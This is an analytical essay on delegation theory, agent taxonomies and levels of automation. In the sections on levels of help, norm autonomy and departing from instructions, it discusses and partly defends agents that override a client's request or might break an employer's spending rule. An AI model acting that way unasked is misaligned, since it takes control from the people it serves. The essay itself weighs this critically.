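The contractor also has some choice about how to interpret its job. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help, which one invented example can illustrate. A client in Rome has a meeting in central Paris at 14:00 on Tuesday and asks her software agent to book the 9:00 flight that morning, which lands at 11:10. The action α is booking that flight. The result g is that she has a seat that gets her to Paris on Tuesday. Both are part of her larger plan to attend the meeting.

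Before the agent books anything, the organiser emails to say the meeting will now start at 11:30. The journey from the airport takes an hour, so a passenger on the 9:00 flight would arrive 40 minutes late. There is also a flight at 6:30.

- *Literal help:* the agent books the 9:00 flight and does nothing else.
- *Overhelp:* it books the 9:00 flight and also arranges for her to join the first 40 minutes by phone. It has gone beyond the request without changing it.
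- *Critical help:* it books the 6:30 flight instead. It has changed the action, but she still gets to Paris on Tuesday.
- *Critical overhelp:* it books the 6:30 flight and also reserves a car to take her to the meeting.
- *Hyper-critical help:* it notices that she has to submit a grant application on Tuesday evening, which she forgot when she planned the trip. It books no flight and arranges for her to attend the whole meeting by video. It has neither performed the action nor achieved the result, for the sake of an interest of hers that she had not considered.

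A later paper by Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000), *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, adds "sub help", presumably for a contractor that does less than the client delegated, such as one that reserves a seat but never pays for it.

The five "levels" of help do not form a single ranking. The first four differ in whether the contractor changes the requested action and whether it does more than the task requires. Literal help does neither, critical help does only the first, overhelp does only the second, and critical overhelp does both, so neither overhelp nor critical help ranks above the other. Hyper-critical help departs furthest from the request but is not necessarily the most helpful, since the client may have wanted to go to Paris for the sake of a conversation over lunch.

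The grade also depends on which result the client delegated. Suppose the meeting had moved to Lyon and the agent booked a flight there. If g was reaching the meeting, this is critical help, because the agent achieved the result in another way. If g was getting to Paris, the agent abandoned both the action and the result, as in hyper-critical help. But it did so for a goal the client already had, so none of the five definitions quite fits. The request "book the 9:00 flight to Paris" is consistent with either result, and the client may not have thought about which she meant.

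All the levels except literal help can cause a conflict, since the client wants B to do α and B is doing something else or extra. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most such conflicts to be brief because the contractor means well and the client has usually *entitled* it to take the initiative, meaning that both know she won't object or be surprised. Sometimes she does object, for one of three reasons. The change may interfere with other parts of her plan, for example if a colleague has booked the adjacent seat on the 9:00 flight so that they can prepare together. She may think the change won't work, perhaps having heard that the crew of the 6:30 flight are on strike. Or she may think changing flights is not the agent's job, whatever the benefits.

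The five levels deliberately leave out conflicts that arise from misunderstanding or from the contractor's own interests. A booking agent that switches flights because an airline pays it commission might look exactly like one that gives critical help, and the levels don't distinguish the two.

### Who can change the terms

Falcone and Castelfranchi presented their levels of help at a 1999 symposium on *adjustable autonomy*, which the organisers defined as dynamically changing an agent's level of autonomy depending on the situation. In *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) argue that both the delegator and the contractor can increase or reduce the contractor's autonomy.

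| | Less autonomy for the agent | More autonomy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Client makes the change | After a booking for the wrong date, she asks to approve every purchase | She will be out of reach for a day and lets the agent rebook without asking |
| Agent makes the change | It finds two Paris meetings in her calendar and asks which one she means | It learns that the meeting has moved and books the earlier flight |

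They attribute the client's adjustments to a crisis of trust, and the contractor's to disagreement about how much trust it has received. An agent may be more or less confident than its client in its own abilities or in the circumstances. The agent with two meetings in the calendar, for instance, is less confident than the client was that her request was clear. Trust is a weaker explanation for the client who will be out of reach. She may trust the agent as much as she did before, and only find it much harder to keep control.

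Either side can adjust the contractor's autonomy along at least four dimensions: how open the task is, how much and what kind of control the client keeps, how strong the delegation is (weak, mild or strong), and whether the contractor may start or reopen negotiations. They call the last of these *meta-autonomy*. An agent that must not change the flight, but may message the client to suggest the earlier one, has little autonomy in execution and some meta-autonomy. Describing this kind of autonomy requires a value for each dimension, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's well-known scale of automation ranks divisions of work between a person and a machine along a single dimension.

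The theory is less developed on when to adjust the terms of delegation. In 1999 Falcone and Castelfranchi left changes over time to future work, and in 2001 they offered what they called preliminary hints about the protocols that clients and contractors would need. A designer can learn from their work who might change the terms and why, but not exactly when an agent should stop and ask.

### Autonomy from norms

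A client's request limits a contractor, and so do the organisation's norms, which are general rules about what members must or must not do. An agent has *norm autonomy* if it can recognise that a norm exists and applies to it, and then decide whether to adopt the norm as a goal.

Suppose the client's employer doesn't allow flights that cost more than €200, and the 6:30 flight costs €240. A booking program whose payment system rejects anything over €200 always complies, but it has no norm autonomy because it doesn't decide whether to comply. Another program, which was never given the rule, buys the ticket. It breaks the rule but has no norm autonomy either, because it can't decide about a rule it doesn't have. A norm-autonomous agent represents the limit explicitly as a rule, weighs it against the client's need to be on time, and might then comply, ask for an exception or buy the ticket anyway.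 Observing a single purchase would not show which kind of program made it.

Recognising a norm and adopting it are different steps, and other agents can influence them in different ways. Promises and threats affect an agent's goals much more directly than its beliefs. For example, an employer can give an agent a reason to obey a spending limit by threatening to refuse reimbursement. The threat may also be evidence that the limit exists, but the agent can't choose to believe that it exists just to avoid a penalty.

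An agent can also be autonomous from its client but not from a norm. The client may let the agent choose any flight it likes, but she can't waive her employer's rule, so the agent is still bound by it. The five levels of help compare only what the agent did with what she delegated, so they leave out the employer's objection. Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that conflicts over roles and permissions go beyond their analysis of plans.

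### Should an agent depart from its instructions?

The most contentious claim in the theory is that a really helpful contractor must sometimes oppose what its client asked for. Falcone and Castelfranchi reason roughly as follows:

1. A client's knowledge of the task and of its contractors is limited, and may be wrong.
2. The client may therefore ask for something that is impossible, useless, harmful to its other goals or simply worse than an alternative.
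3. The contractor may have newer or better information and more expertise.
4. What the client ultimately wants is to achieve its goals, not to have its words carried out.
5. A contractor that can work out those goals and find other ways to achieve them can therefore help more by departing from the request.

The fourth premise is implicit, and it isn't always true. For example, a client who is testing the airline's website wants that booking made and no other. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because Falcone and Castelfranchi allow the contractor either to *propose* a different action or to *execute* it. The premises give a strong reason for proposing, but they support executing only if asking would take too much time or other resources.

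A small calculation shows how much this matters. Compared with literally booking the 9:00 flight, suppose that switching to the 6:30 is worth 100 points to the client if the agent has understood her situation correctly, and costs her 200 if it hasn't. Let *p* be the probability that it has, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. If she always replies in time and knows the right answer, then

value of switching without asking = 100*p* − 200(1 − *p*),

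value of asking first = 100*p* − *c*.

Asking is better whenever *c* is less than 200(1 − *p*). An agent that is right 90% of the time should ask if the interruption loses her less than 20 points, and one that is right 99% of the time should ask only if it loses her less than 2. If she can't be reached, the agent should switch only if *p* is above two-thirds, and otherwise follow the request. A contractor with good judgment can depart from its instructions more often, but for most of this range, asking is better than acting alone when the interruption is minor.

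Falcone and Castelfranchi concede that such a contractor is less predictable. The better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, they write, the less quickly and passively obedient it is, and the more likely it is to do something the client didn't expect. Critical help makes the agent's *action* harder to predict but can make the *result* easier to predict, since a client whose agent adapts to changes can be more confident of getting to her meeting. The colleague in the next seat on the 9:00 flight does not benefit, because he was relying on the action.

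They answer that a client should judge a contractor's abilities separately rather than trust or distrust it as a whole. Leaving a task open requires trust in several abilities, including finding a plan, choosing between plans, persisting with one, obtaining resources and checking the outcome. A client who trusts the contractor to find flights but not to judge which meetings matter can delegate only the search. This limits surprises to the parts of the task where the client is willing to accept them.

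This answer is sensible but incomplete. The first premise of their argument was that the client's knowledge of its contractors may be wrong, but the client now has to judge each of a contractor's abilities separately. A client that is unsure cannot always compensate by adding checks. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out in *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy* (2002) that control can make a contractor more or less reliable, depending on the circumstances, and can increase or decrease trust. A client that approves every purchase would catch a booking for the wrong date, but the last seat on the 6:30 flight might sell while the agent waits.

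The contractor can do some of the judging. Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021), in *Investigating Adjustable Social Autonomy in Human Robot Interaction*, designed a simulation in which a robot learns how far to trust its own ability to perceive and model its user. They intended it to show that such a robot can keep its user satisfied even as that ability gets worse. In the terms of the calculation, the robot estimates *p* for itself. That helps only if its estimate is good, and simulated users may be easier to satisfy than real ones.

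Researchers have also tried the theory with real users in a museum. Cantucci's *Collaborative Autonomy* describes a pilot study in which 26 people met Nao, a small humanoid robot that used the theory's model of delegation to recommend an exhibition. *Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2024) reports an experiment on the same kind of task, in which the robot used different levels of autonomy in adopting the user's request. As its autonomy rose, people became more satisfied with the tour but less satisfied with the robot. Their greater satisfaction with the tour supports the claim that departing from a request can serve the client better. Their lower satisfaction with the robot suggests that the client may like the helper less for it, even when little is at stake.

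## Software-agent taxonomies of the 1990s

The theory of delegation grades the relation between a client and a contractor, and assumes that a software contractor is an agent. But people who classified the software of the mid-1990s first had to decide which programs counted as agents, because publishers were calling almost any program an agent.

### The payroll program as a test

Franklin and Graesser tested existing definitions of an agent on a payroll program, which hardly anyone would call an agent. Several of the definitions did not clearly exclude it.

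| Source of the definition | What an agent must do | Does a payroll program qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Sense and act | Yes, if input counts as sensing and output as acting |
| Pattie Maes, MIT | Act autonomously towards goals in a complex, dynamic environment | Unclear |
| IBM | Act for a user, with some independence and some knowledge of the user's goals | Perhaps, if it starts itself on a certain day each month |
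| Wooldridge and Jennings | Have the four properties of weak agency | Perhaps, if it has a graphical interface and a primitive language |
| Michael Coen, MIT | Hold dialogues, negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information | Almost certainly not |
| Brustoloni | Act purposefully in the real world | No, and neither does any other software |

A group at Apple had also required agents to be persistent, to distinguish them from subroutines. Franklin and Graesser considered this an important addition but doubted the group's other requirement, that an agent have a special purpose.

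Their own definition of an autonomous agent has five clauses:

1. *It is situated in an environment and is part of it.* Whether something is an agent therefore depends on where it is. A robot whose only sensors are visual is not an agent in the dark.
2. *It senses that environment and acts on it.* Nobody else has to feed it input, or interpret and use its output.
3. *It does so over time.* A software agent, once started, typically runs until it decides to stop.
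4. *It pursues its own agenda.* The agenda may consist of evolved drives, as in animals, or of goals that a designer built in. This asks much less than Luck and d'Inverno's definition, which requires an autonomous agent to have motivations that generate goals.
5. *Its actions affect what it senses later.*

The payroll program fails the last clause because its output would not normally change what it reads next time. It also fails the third because it "runs once and then goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. Franklin and Graesser believed that one or both clauses exclude most ordinary programs, however broadly one defines the environment.

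A spell checker that a writer runs from a word processor is typically not an agent, for the same reasons. One that monitors the writer's typing and corrects mistakes on the fly "might well be an agent". It runs for as long as the writer works, and its corrections change the text it monitors. Both programs do the same task and could use the same dictionary, so the difference lies in how they are connected to the document.

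That makes the boundary easier to cross than the payroll example suggests. Suppose the payroll program calculates tax from each employee's total pay so far that year. In April it then reads the total it wrote in March, so it satisfies the fifth clause. If a programmer also leaves it running all month to check the date every hour, it arguably satisfies the third, though it calculates everyone's pay exactly as before. Franklin and Graesser could accept this, since their definition concerns a system's relation to its environment, but a small change in how a company runs its software can then turn a program into an agent.

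The definition also applies at more than one scale. Sumpy, a program that maintains a Unix file system, has four parts: one wanders through the directories, one compresses files, one backs them up, and one puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Each part senses, acts and runs continuously with its own simple agenda, so Franklin and Graesser count all four as agents and Sumpy as both an agent and a multi-agent system. A group of scheduling programs that interacts only once, to arrange an appointment, is not an agent because the group does not persist.

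Some of Sumpy's parts can suppress the actions of others, which raises the question of whether the suppressed parts are autonomous. Franklin and Graesser reply that a person in jail has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous. This reply works for their broad notion of autonomy. In the theory of delegation, though, the wandering part is not autonomous *from the compressing part* about when to act, and a designer would need to know that.

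### Does the thermostat refute the definition?

Franklin and Graesser say a thermostat satisfies every clause of their definition of an agent, though it has only one or two senses, one action and an "absurdly simple control structure". It measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next.

They don't think this refutes their definition, because in their view only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries, and any definition of a real-world category will give odd results at the extremes. They were also trying to define the broadest class of agents. They concede that this class is probably too large to be useful as it stands, and they expect people to add requirements for particular purposes.

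This defence is reasonable but limited. Someone who thinks a thermostat is obviously not an agent is using a narrower sense of the word, such as the 1998 definition by Jennings and colleagues, which requires flexible action. The broad definition admits a thermostat but excludes a program that can calculate the pay and tax of thousands of people, so it tests for continuous interaction with an environment and has little to do with sophistication.

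Franklin and Graesser's own list of properties raises a more serious difficulty. They say that every agent is goal-oriented, meaning that it "does not simply act in response to the environment". An ordinary thermostat does simply act in response to the environment, so either it is not an agent or some agents are not goal-oriented in this sense. Their definition avoids the conflict because it requires only an agenda, which a temperature setting can supply.

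### Nine properties and a family tree

The full list has nine properties, of which the first four follow from the definition and belong to every agent.

| Property | Meaning | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Responds in time to changes in the environment | Yes |
| Autonomous | Controls its own actions | Yes |
| Goal-oriented | Does not simply respond to the environment | Yes |
| Temporally continuous | Runs continuously | Yes |
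| Communicative | Communicates with other agents, perhaps including people | No |
| Learning | Changes its behaviour because of past experience | No |
| Mobile | Moves itself from one machine to another | No |
| Flexible | Does not follow a script | No |
| Character | Has a believable personality and emotional state | No |

Jennings and colleagues used "flexible" to mean responsive, pro-active and social, whereas Franklin and Graesser used it only for unscripted actions.

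Each of the five optional properties is either present or absent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible classes of agent. The usual rule for checklists ranks one class above another if it has all of the other's properties and at least one more. This rule can rank 211 of the 496 possible pairs of classes. In the remaining 285 pairs, such as learning agents and mobile agents, each class has a property the other lacks.

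Besides this matrix of properties, Franklin and Graesser tried a tree modeled on biological taxonomy. Its top level, which they compare to kingdoms, divides agents into biological, robotic and computational agents. Computational agents divide into software agents and artificial-life agents, which operate in simulated environments. Software agents divide into task-specific agents such as Sumpy, entertainment agents such as Julia (a program written to converse with people), and computer viruses.

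Franklin and Graesser describe their tree of agent types as a taxonomy of natural kinds, categories that exist whether or not anyone finds them convenient. Their evidence is that people in every culture, and even very young children, distinguish animate organisms, artifacts and abstract concepts. At most, this supports the top level of the tree. Lower down, the tree separates task-specific agents from entertainment agents by what people use them for, but separates viruses from both by how they spread, so a virus that displays a joke could be classed as either a virus or an entertainment agent.

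The tree also cannot grade agents, because being on a different branch does not make a robot more of an agent than a bacterium. Franklin and Graesser considered extending the tree below the level of viruses with yes-or-no questions about whether an agent plans, learns, can move, or communicates. They noticed that such a tree would sort agents by subsets of a pool of features. The matrix already does this, and the tree would only add an arbitrary order to the questions.

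### Nwana's seven types

*Software agents* (Nwana, 1996), a survey by Hyacinth Nwana of BT Laboratories, begins with several ways of classifying agents. Agents can be *static* or *mobile*. *Deliberative* agents reason and plan with an internal symbolic model, while *reactive* agents have no such model and respond directly to the present situation. Agents can also be classified by their major roles, such as managing information from the World Wide Web. *Hybrid* agents combine two or more design philosophies.

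The remaining method classifies agents by three "primary" attributes: autonomy, learning and cooperation. Nwana drew these as three overlapping circles and named the overlaps. Collaborative agents combine autonomy with cooperation, and interface agents combine autonomy with learning. Collaborative learning agents cooperate and learn without being autonomous, though he knew of no examples and dropped them from the final list. Smart agents would do all three equally well, but he thought none existed yet.

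Nwana counts a system as an agent only if it has at least two of the three attributes of autonomy, cooperation and learning. Most expert systems are largely autonomous but typically neither cooperate nor learn, so Nwana excludes them. The same rule excludes the thermostat. A spell checker that corrects text on the fly would qualify only if it also learned, for example by no longer changing a surname that its user keeps restoring.

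Nwana's types are less exact than they look when drawn as circles, because they depend on emphasis. He says that collaborative agents may learn and interface agents may cooperate, but that these abilities are not the main emphasis of their types. He gives no way to measure emphasis, so two people could classify the same program differently.

His final list contains seven types, which he reached by several different routes.

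| Type | Basis for the type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | Autonomy and cooperation | Programs that jointly arrange a visitor's schedule |
| Interface | Autonomy and learning | A calendar program that learns its user's habits |
| Mobile | Movement between computers | A program that visits airline databases |
| Information | Role | A program that manages information from the Web |
| Reactive | Internal design | Agents in the style of Brooks's robots |
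| Hybrid | A mixture of designs | A robot with both reflexes and a planner |
| Smart | All three primary attributes | None yet |

The visitor program, from Carnegie Mellon University, shows why Nwana thought cooperation so important, since its value comes from combining parts that each do something fairly simple. One group of agents looks up the visitor's interests and finds suitable members of staff. Another agent queries the staff members' calendar agents to find out whether and when they can meet the visitor, emails staff who have no calendar agent, collects the answers and books rooms. A human organiser can correct the result.

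Nwana knew that his single list had "collapsed" a space of many dimensions. Combining static or mobile, reactive or deliberative, and the four types from the overlapping circles gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 classes, such as "mobile reactive collaborative agents", even without counting roles.

Both of the survey's official reviewers objected to the typology. The first wanted two dimensions and thought that information, interface and collaborative agents are defined by what they do, while mobile, reactive and hybrid agents are defined by their underlying technology. The second made a similar point but suggested a different classification.

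Nwana disagreed "to a large degree." He replied that collaborative and interface agents are defined by what they *are*, and only information agents by what they do. He also argued that reactive agents are more than a technique for building the other types, because they have their own philosophy and hypothesis. He granted that an agent does not need to be mobile. He added that an earlier, more hierarchical version of his typology had been less clear, and that other typologies were just as contentious.

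He concedes more in his reply than he seems to have intended, because if some types depend on what an agent is, some on what it does and some on how it moves or how its designer built it, the list has more than the two dimensions the reviewer asked for. Having its own philosophy also doesn't make the reactive type an alternative to the information type, since a program that fetches web pages by fixed rules could belong to both. Similarly, a program that visits airlines could be a mobile, collaborative and information agent. The types are therefore not proper alternatives, because belonging to one doesn't rule out belonging to the others.

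Nwana's better defence is that he had "deliberately traded in accuracy for clarity". A survey needs headings, and the first reviewer agreed that most agents in the literature would fit under Nwana's. The headings are harder to use for comparing agents, because no type ranks above any other except smart agents, which combine every primary attribute.

### IBM's three axes

Gilbert and colleagues kept the dimensions separate in a 1995 white paper on IBM's agent strategy. IBM's 1996 technical paper *Intelligent Agent Resource Manager* gives the same definition of an intelligent agent almost word for word and places agents on three axes.

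| Axis | What it grades | Steps, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Autonomy and authority | Asynchrony, user representation, then interaction with data, applications, services and other agents |
| Intelligence | Reasoning and learned behaviour | Preferences, reasoning, planning, learning |
| Mobility | Movement through the network | Static, mobile scripts, mobile objects |

A program at the bottom of the agency axis runs asynchronously, so it can work while its user does something else. A program at the top can negotiate with other agents, for instance to schedule a meeting or hold an electronic auction. On the mobility axis, a mobile script is sent to another machine before it starts running, so it carries no record of work in progress. A mobile object can stop partway through its work, move with its current state, and continue where it left off.

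An L-shaped line on IBM's diagram marks the minimum for an intelligent agent. The shape probably means that a program needs both some agency and some intelligence, whereas a diagonal line would let a great deal of one make up for a lack of the other. There is no minimum for mobility, since IBM describes most agents in use at the time as static, with some reasoning.

IBM's example of such an agent works with a program for reading Internet news. Every half-hour, a timer event triggers a rule that makes the news program fetch new articles. When an article on Java security arrives in a Java language discussion group, another rule saves it in the user's personal collection.

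The second system is a flight-booking agent from *A Panoramic Overview of the Different Agent Types*, the part of Nwana's survey that examines the types one by one. Its user wants a non-smoking seat on a flight that leaves Baltimore between 7:00 and 9:30 and reaches Austin before noon, with at most one connection and no change of planes at Chicago O'Hare. The agent travels to the airlines' computers, searches their databases, and returns with a schedule for her to accept or reject.

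| Axis | News agent | Flight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Applications | Services |
| Intelligence | Reasoning | Preferences or reasoning |
| Mobility | Static | Mobile object |

The comparison depends on whether the flight agent counts as reasoning about which flights connect. If it does, it is at least as high as the news agent on every axis and ranks above it. If it only checks each itinerary against a list of preferences, it is lower on intelligence, and neither agent ranks above the other.

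The agency scores are also misleading because they combine access and authority, which need separate axes. IBM defines agency as autonomy and authority, but four of its six steps concern what the agent can interact with. The flight agent scores higher than the news agent because it deals with outside services, even though it has to wait for its user's decision and the news agent files articles without asking anyone. A program with access to every service on the network but permission only to display results would score higher still.

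The intelligence axis has a different problem, which is that an agent can skip a step. IBM describes an optional component that watches events and changes the agent's rules, and calls this learning. With this component, the news agent would have preferences, reasoning and learning, which is the top step, but not planning, the step below it. Mobility is the only axis on which each step clearly includes the abilities of the one before it.

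### One news agent, three verdicts

Franklin and Graesser's scheme has four required properties, followed by a checklist. Nwana's requires at least two of three attributes, then lists types of agent. IBM's is a profile with a minimum on two axes. The three schemes also differ on which systems count as agents.

| System | Franklin and Graesser | Nwana | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No, because it is not software |
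| Payroll program | No | No | Doubtful |
| Spell checker that corrects on the fly | Probably | Only if it learns | Depends on whether it stores the user's preferences |
| News agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flight agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for the news and flight agents follow each scheme's stated rules. IBM uses the news agent to illustrate an intelligent agent, but it neither learns nor cooperates with other agents, so it has only one of Nwana's three attributes. Adding the optional learning component would make it an interface agent.

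The same property also has different roles in different schemes. Learning is optional for Franklin and Graesser, one of three primary attributes for Nwana, and the highest level on an axis for IBM. Running continuously is essential for Franklin and Graesser, but Nwana lists it among secondary attributes, alongside truthfulness and whether an agent gets "fed up" with repeated requests. Converting a grade from one scheme to another therefore requires examining the system again.

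IBM's profile is more detailed than the checklist but can rank only a slightly larger share of pairs. Its axes have six, four and three steps, which makes 72 positions and 2,556 possible pairs. Of these pairs, 1,188 can be ranked, or about 46%, compared with 43% for Franklin and Graesser's 32 classes. The profile's main advantage is that it shows on which axis two agents differ and by how many steps.

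A higher position in a taxonomy need not make an agent more useful. A calendar assistant at Carnegie Mellon learned several thousand rules about its users' preferences over five user-years of use, but its developers said they had yet to show that such knowledge could significantly reduce users' workload. Bob Balaban, a systems architect at Lotus, said he knew exactly what he wanted and doubted that most people wanted an agent to guess their desires.

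### What later researchers kept

Müller (1998), in *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents*, refers readers to both Franklin and Graesser's taxonomy and Nwana's, but organises his own survey into reactive, deliberative and interacting agents, followed by hybrids that combine them. Reactive and hybrid agents also appear among Nwana's seven types, and Müller's interacting agents are close to Nwana's collaborative ones. Nwana's interface, information and mobile agents are not among Müller's main headings.

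Müller's first part is about architecture, so he has little reason to sort programs by role there, and the absence of those types does not show that researchers had lost interest in them. In the second part he proposes a separate taxonomy of applications and gives guidelines for choosing a design to suit each one. He therefore separates design from application, which Nwana's reviewer had criticised the seven types for mixing. His three main designs also correspond to three of the four properties of weak agency, since he associates reactive agents with reactivity, deliberative agents with pro-activeness, and interacting agents with social behaviour.

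Toolmakers kept some of the other types. Huhns and Singh wrote in 1998 that they built mobile agents with IBM's Aglets, multi-agent systems with Stanford's JATLite, and personalised interface agents with AgentSoft's Agent Builder. Nwana's headings overlapped, but they were practical for someone choosing a toolkit.

The nineteenth chapter of an AI textbook, *Intelligent Agents*, divides agents into biologic, robotic and computational ones, as the top of Franklin and Graesser's tree does, and then concentrates on software. Serenko and Detlor later cite the IBM white paper to support the idea that an agent needs basic reasoning to learn from experience. That would justify putting learning above reasoning on the intelligence axis, but Q-learning is a counterexample because it learns by adjusting a table of numbers and draws no inferences.

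### Why mobility faded

In 1996, IBM expected agents to expand along both the agency and mobility axes in the near future. According to *A Panoramic Overview of the Different Agent Types*, the popular computing press had led the public to treat "agent" as almost synonymous with "mobile agent". A separate myth equated mobile agents with Telescript, a language cleverly marketed by the California company General Magic. Few applications existed. The first commercial one was Sony's Magic Link, a handheld communicator, and France Telecom had a prototype that combined railway tickets with car hire.

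Nwana's account already contains the most likely reason for the decline. He considered mobility neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent, and its benefits largely "non-functional", because static agents could do the same work at a higher cost. The case for mobility therefore depended on prices and connection speeds, which were changing quickly.

A static program might have to download details of more than 200 flights, while the mobile flight agent takes up less than 2 kilobytes. If each flight needs 100 bytes and the agent is 2 kilobytes each way, a 14,400-bit-per-second modem takes about 11 seconds to download 200 flights and about 2 seconds to transfer the agent both ways. At 10 million bits per second, the agent saves about a hundredth of a second.

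The comparison assumes, even for a slow connection, that the airline's computer can only send long lists. If it can accept the user's conditions as a query, the static program sends a short message and receives only the flights that match. The airline's computer still does the search, but it doesn't have to run a stranger's program.

Every computer on a mobile agent's route also needed software to receive, unpack and restart the agent. IBM's plans included checking each agent's identity, detecting tampering, billing, and stopping malicious or badly written agents from using up the machine's resources. Franklin and Graesser had warned that a user might be unable to call a mobile agent back, and their taxonomy placed computer viruses in the same branch as useful software agents.

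Another argument for mobility was that agents could work while their users were offline. In Pen-Based Computing, White, of General Magic, noted that subscribers paying $9.95 a month got nothing from the network in a month when they didn't log on. An agent could represent them there while they were away. But a program that stays on one permanently connected server can do that too, so the argument is a reason to give users an agent on the network but not a reason for the agent to move.

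## Levels of automation between human and machine

IBM's agency axis combined what a program can reach with what it may decide, so a program that needed permission for everything could still score near the top. Human factors engineers had been grading what a machine may decide separately since 1978, because they worked on machines that people already operated remotely. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people on the surface control undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors.

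Many undersea jobs differ each time, so fixed machinery can't do them, and in 1978 nobody knew how to build a robot that could do them alone. Sheridan and Verplank's compromise was *supervisory control*, in which a computer runs the machine for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and sometimes operates it directly or reprograms it.

SUPERMAN, a system T. L. Brooks was then developing at MIT, worked this way. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and stored a short list of commands. The arm then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on, so the arm let go, moved back and repeated the cycle. The operator could halt everything with a STOP button or take over by pulling on the control stick.

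### Ten ways to deal with a seized nut

Suppose the nut is still on after 50 cycles. The arm could keep turning, grip harder, cut the bolt or leave it alone. The table shows how this decision would be made at each of the ten levels of automation. It follows the condensed version of the levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces.

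| Level | What the computer does | The seized nut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator thinks of the options, picks one and works the arm |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists all four |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | It lists gripping harder and cutting |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests cutting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | It cuts once the operator presses "yes" |
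| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It cuts after 30 seconds unless the operator presses "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | It cuts and reports the cut |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | It cuts, and the operator has to ask what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | It cuts, and reports this only if its program rates the cut as important |
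| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | It cuts, whatever the operator wants |

Up to level 5, the bolt is cut only if the operator acts. At level 6, the operator can only veto the cut, and from level 7 onwards, the operator can only find out about it afterwards, if at all.

The step from approval to veto matters most when the operator isn't paying attention. Suppose the computer's choice is wrong one time in 20, and the operator misses one message in ten but judges the others correctly. If the operator is equally likely to miss good and bad choices, then in 1,000 decisions the operator misses 95 good ones and 5 bad ones. At level 5, none of these 100 actions goes ahead, so 95 useful ones are lost or delayed. At level 6, all of them go ahead, including the 5 mistakes. Level 5 is better if a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as missing a good one. A mistake could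 easily be that harmful when cutting a bolt, but not when giving a nut another half-turn.

The 1978 version was more detailed than the list most people now cite. It ran to three pages and broke each level into steps: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human what happened. Arrows showed how the human's steps and the computer's depended on each other. Some of the wording also changed. At the original level 6, the computer informed the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which is more generous than the later version's restricted time to veto. At the original level 10, the computer could tell the human what it had done if it decided to, whereas in the later version it ignores the human.

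### The same levels at four stages

The ten levels mainly describe choosing and acting, but a machine can also help before there is anything to choose. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the work into four stages and graded the automation of each one separately:

- *Information acquisition* is sensing and recording data, for example by scanning the seabed with sonar.
- *Information analysis* is drawing conclusions from the data, such as predicting that two aircraft will come too close.
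- *Decision selection* is choosing what to do.
- *Action implementation* is doing it.

They thought the scale could apply to all four stages with some modification, although the number of levels would differ. Some modification is clearly necessary, since vetoing a sonar reading, for example, has no clear meaning.

One example was a ballistic missile defence system with fairly high automation in the first three stages but little in the fourth, so a person kept full control over firing. A single automation rating for the whole system would not show this difference between stages.

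Two hypothetical undersea systems show how much such profiles can differ. The first, a survey assistant, scans a pipeline and reports every likely crack, showing its raw images only on request. It suggests one place to inspect, and the operator inspects it by hand. The second is a repair arm. The operator aims the camera and diagnoses the fault, and the computer offers a short list of repairs. The arm then carries out the chosen repair without further help and reports the result.

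| Stage | Survey assistant | Repair arm |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 8 | 1 |
| Information analysis | 7 | 1 |
| Decision selection | 4 | 3 |
| Action implementation | 1 | 7 |

This is a multidimensional profile of automation, like IBM's three axes, and neither system ranks above the other. If every stage had ten levels, there would be 10,000 possible profiles, and only about 18% of pairs of them could be ranked.

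Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant designers to use their model. A designer would choose a level of automation for each stage, then check the likely effects on the operator's workload, awareness, skill and tendency to trust the machine too much. Next, the designer would consider how reliable the automation was and how serious a mistake would be. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and his colleagues favoured high automation of information handling, but high automation of decisions only when the risk was low.

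### When the automation fails

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers typically leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. But someone who rarely controls the process by hand loses practice, and then has to take over when the process is hardest to control. Watching for such moments is also difficult, because people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens.

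Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested how the division of work affects these problems. Thirty people did a simulated control task with targets moving across a display, and the automation failed several times. Endsley and Kaber measured performance, workload and *situation awareness*, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. They used their own ten-level scale, which assigns each of four functions to the human, the computer or both.

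| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting one | Implementing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In normal operation, people benefited most when the computer implemented the chosen option. But when the automation failed, those who had not been implementing options themselves recovered less well. One would expect this pattern from Bainbridge's argument.

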